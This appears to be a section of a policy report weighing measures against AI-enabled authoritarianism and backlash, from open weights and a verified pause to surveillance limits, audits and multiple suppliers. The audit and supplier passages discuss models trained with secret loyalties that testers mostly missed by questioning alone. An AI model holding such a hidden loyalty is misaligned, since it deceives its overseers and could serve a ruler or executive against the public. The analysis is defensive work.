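A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. This makes access less exclusive and lets researchers study the model without the developer's permission.

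However, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Open weights also help authoritarian governments that can't build such models themselves. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an open model from Meta for military use, although Meta's licence forbade it. And access to the same model doesn't necessarily give people equal power, because a government with a million chips can run far more copies than a newspaper with ten.

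Cheap, open models could reduce resentment of the companies that dominate AI. But if terrorists used one in an attack, the government couldn't withdraw it and might restrict many harmless models instead. Releasing only models that are behind the frontier, after outsiders have tested them, would avoid some of this danger, but it would leave the largest advantage with the companies and governments that have the newest systems.

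### A verified pause

In Barnett's plan, governments would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. They would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and let rival countries inspect for violations. People could keep using existing models.

The limit would also require restrictions on research. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years at the slowest rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the fastest. Barnett therefore suggests that governments could keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

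A pause would delay the tools a dictator might want most, but it would give governments more power over chips and researchers while it lasted. Barak worries about that power and adds that a pause could protect the leading companies from competition, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved the advantage of countries that already had the bomb. But a pause doesn't have to concentrate power. He was pleasantly surprised by *AI 2040 Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, which combines a pause with full transparency about research and broad access to AI.

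More time could also help governments deal with job losses before people become desperate, although Barak doubts that they would use it well. Governments responded quickly to Covid-19 but have been slow on climate change, which is gradual and politically contested, as the risks from AI may be.

The 2026 calls to slow AI development fell well short of a verified pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment.

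Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after safety incidents, but it will decide for itself when to resume. Competition can also weaken promises to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

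### Income support and shared ownership

Governments could tax AI profits and pay displaced workers, or give everyone a share in the companies. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth's *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020) gives some evidence that this would reduce instability. In European countries between 1919 and 2008, cuts in public spending tended to be followed by more riots, demonstrations and other unrest. The study is about cuts to existing support, though, and new payments might reduce unrest less than cuts increase it.

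Whether payments protect people from authoritarian misuse depends on who controls the payments. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of people who had signed petitions for a vote to remove him, and his supporters turned the list into a searchable database. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues (2011) found that the signatories' earnings fell by about 5 percent after the list's release. If most people depended on a government payment, a ruler could punish them far more severely by stopping it, and AI could help him decide whose payment to stop.

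Shared ownership might be safer if people owned the assets directly. Alaska comes close. It invests oil revenue in a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, but residents don't own shares in the fund. In 2016, the governor used his veto to cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

A government that owned shares in AI companies could use the income to pay its citizens, but it would also gain influence over what the companies build. Abrams reports that Trump planned to discuss government investment with the heads of leading AI firms. An independent fund that owned the shares but gave the president no say in the companies' decisions would reduce this danger.

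### A local veto over data centres

A town with a veto can require approval from voters or the council for any large data centre. This gives residents lasting influence, unlike a temporary moratorium.

Nuclear waste is a useful comparison because people also object to storing it near their homes. Finnish law lets a municipality refuse a nuclear facility, and in 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept a permanent waste store. In the United States, Nevada's governor vetoed a similar store at Yucca Mountain in 2002, but Congress overrode him. The state kept fighting, and the federal government abandoned the project within a decade. Eurajoki already had nuclear reactors, so its residents may have been unusually willing. Still, the two cases suggest that giving people a veto they can rely on doesn't always stop construction, and that a government may fail to build even after overriding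 a veto.

A local veto over data centres does little about authoritarian misuse, and could make it worse if companies moved their data centres to autocracies. It may also be unfair, because a rich town can refuse a data centre more easily than a poor one that needs the tax revenue.

### Legal limits on automated surveillance

Some measures might reduce both risks. Limits on automated surveillance, for example, take a tool away from rulers and remove one grievance behind backlash. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring and the indiscriminate collection of face images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. The Act allows police to use live facial recognition in public only for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

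The EU's AI Act exempts national security, and the EU has delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include many used by police and border agencies, until December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Most of the limits in the United States are in state law. Washington state generally requires a warrant before agencies use facial recognition for continuous surveillance. A 2025 Montana law stops police from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed a national bill with a similar purpose in 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

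Limits on surveillance could in principle let a terrorist escape notice. But police can still watch a particular suspect with a warrant, so the loss of security is much smaller than one might infer from Bostrom's argument.

Technical safeguards could support the law. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* recommends privacy protections, systems whose workings people can inspect, and tools that help users resist surveillance. It says public-sector AI almost never has safeguards switched on by default. A later government can't get records of people's movements from software that never stored them, although it could replace the software.

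### AI for courts, legislatures and the press

Barak wants oversight bodies to have AI. It could read every document in an investigation, so an agency couldn't hide wrongdoing in a large volume of paperwork. Its operators could also erase its memory afterwards, which might make it safer to show it secrets that no journalist or legislative assistant could see.

Legislatures' and courts' use of AI for oversight is mostly untested. The US House of Representatives began giving staff Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, a year after banning it, but helping staff write emails doesn't show that AI can help them investigate a security agency. Two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors and acknowledged in October 2025 that their staff had used AI to prepare them. Courts also can't supervise an AI company very well if they rely on that company's model. And better AI doesn't help an investigator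 if the government refuses to hand over the documents.

### Audits and several suppliers

Auditors could look for secret loyalties before a government uses a model. They would need to know how the company trained the model. They would also need access to the training data, since Lamerton and Roger's testers mostly missed a loyalty when they could only question the model. Nobody has shown that audits can reliably find a broad loyalty in a leading model.

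Existing American laws deal more with safety in general. California requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws focus on catastrophic harm, so a company could probably comply without checking its models for loyalty to its own chief executive.

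On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The auditor could be a useful check on executives, but probably not on the president, who said he would choose the person to oversee the accord.

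Governments could also buy from several independent suppliers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties and spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. In 2025, the Pentagon gave contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but it can reverse that purchasing decision.

Having several suppliers reduces the risk only if their systems check one another. Suppose each of four suppliers independently has a 5 percent chance of selling a secretly loyal model. The chance that all four do so is less than one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is about 19 percent, so having four suppliers would be more dangerous than having one if any single system could launch drones by itself. If two systems had to agree, at least two would have to be compromised, and the chance of that is only about 1.4 percent.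 Having more suppliers also makes any one company's refusal less effective.

### Public participation

People may accept a decision more readily if they helped make it. In 2024, Taiwan's government invited randomly chosen citizens to discuss online fraud, including AI-made videos of celebrities. About 450 took part, and parliament later passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers. This shows that public discussion can contribute to legislation, but not that it makes people less angry about AI.

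Public participation can backfire if officials ignore the result, and companies can use it to make decisions look democratic. Abrams reports that only 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Many people may therefore want a binding vote rather than another consultation. A binding vote also does more to prevent authoritarian misuse, though a majority could still vote to surveil an unpopular minority.

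### What the new Congress could change

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies, surveillance, data centres and the White House's ties to industry. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale also expects them to ask what limits govern the military's use of AI. They can hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's consent.

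New laws will be harder to pass. Democrats need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto would take 67 in the Senate and about 290 in the House. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that Trump's executive orders and rules on buying AI remain in force. They include a June order that led to work on a voluntary framework with leading developers.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes proposals from Senator Maria Cantwell for independent audits before release, enforceable safety standards and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue developers when AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person, which could narrow the accountability gap. According to the article, Congress is now much less likely to override state AI laws.

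Data centres have brought the parties closer together. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from some data-centre costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill still needed a final vote. Even if it became law and eased the backlash, it would not limit surveillance.

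| Measure | Authoritarian misuse | Backlash instability |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Argument: worse, because few people have the best AI | Argument: better, if it prevents an attack |
| State-run project | Argument: less risk from companies, more from rulers | Argument: better if open, worse if secret |
| Open weights | Evidence: helped military researchers in an autocracy. Argument: reduces exclusive access | Argument: less resentment, but an attack could cause panic |
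| Verified pause | Argument: delays dangerous tools, but inspectors gain power | Argument: gives governments time to prepare |
| Income support or shared ownership | Evidence: a government can punish opponents through their incomes | Evidence: spending cuts preceded unrest in Europe |
| Local veto | Argument: little effect | Evidence: two nuclear-waste cases suggest it may help |
| Limits on surveillance | Evidence: city bans helped, but police found ways around them | Evidence: mixed, from Poland and East Germany |
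| AI for oversight bodies | Argument: better, if they can get the documents | Argument: better, if people see abuses corrected |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Evidence: data checks can find a narrow loyalty in small models | Argument: better, if people trust the auditors |
| Several suppliers | Argument: better, if no system can act alone | Argument: little effect |
| Public participation | Argument: better, if decisions are binding | Argument: better, unless officials ignore the result |
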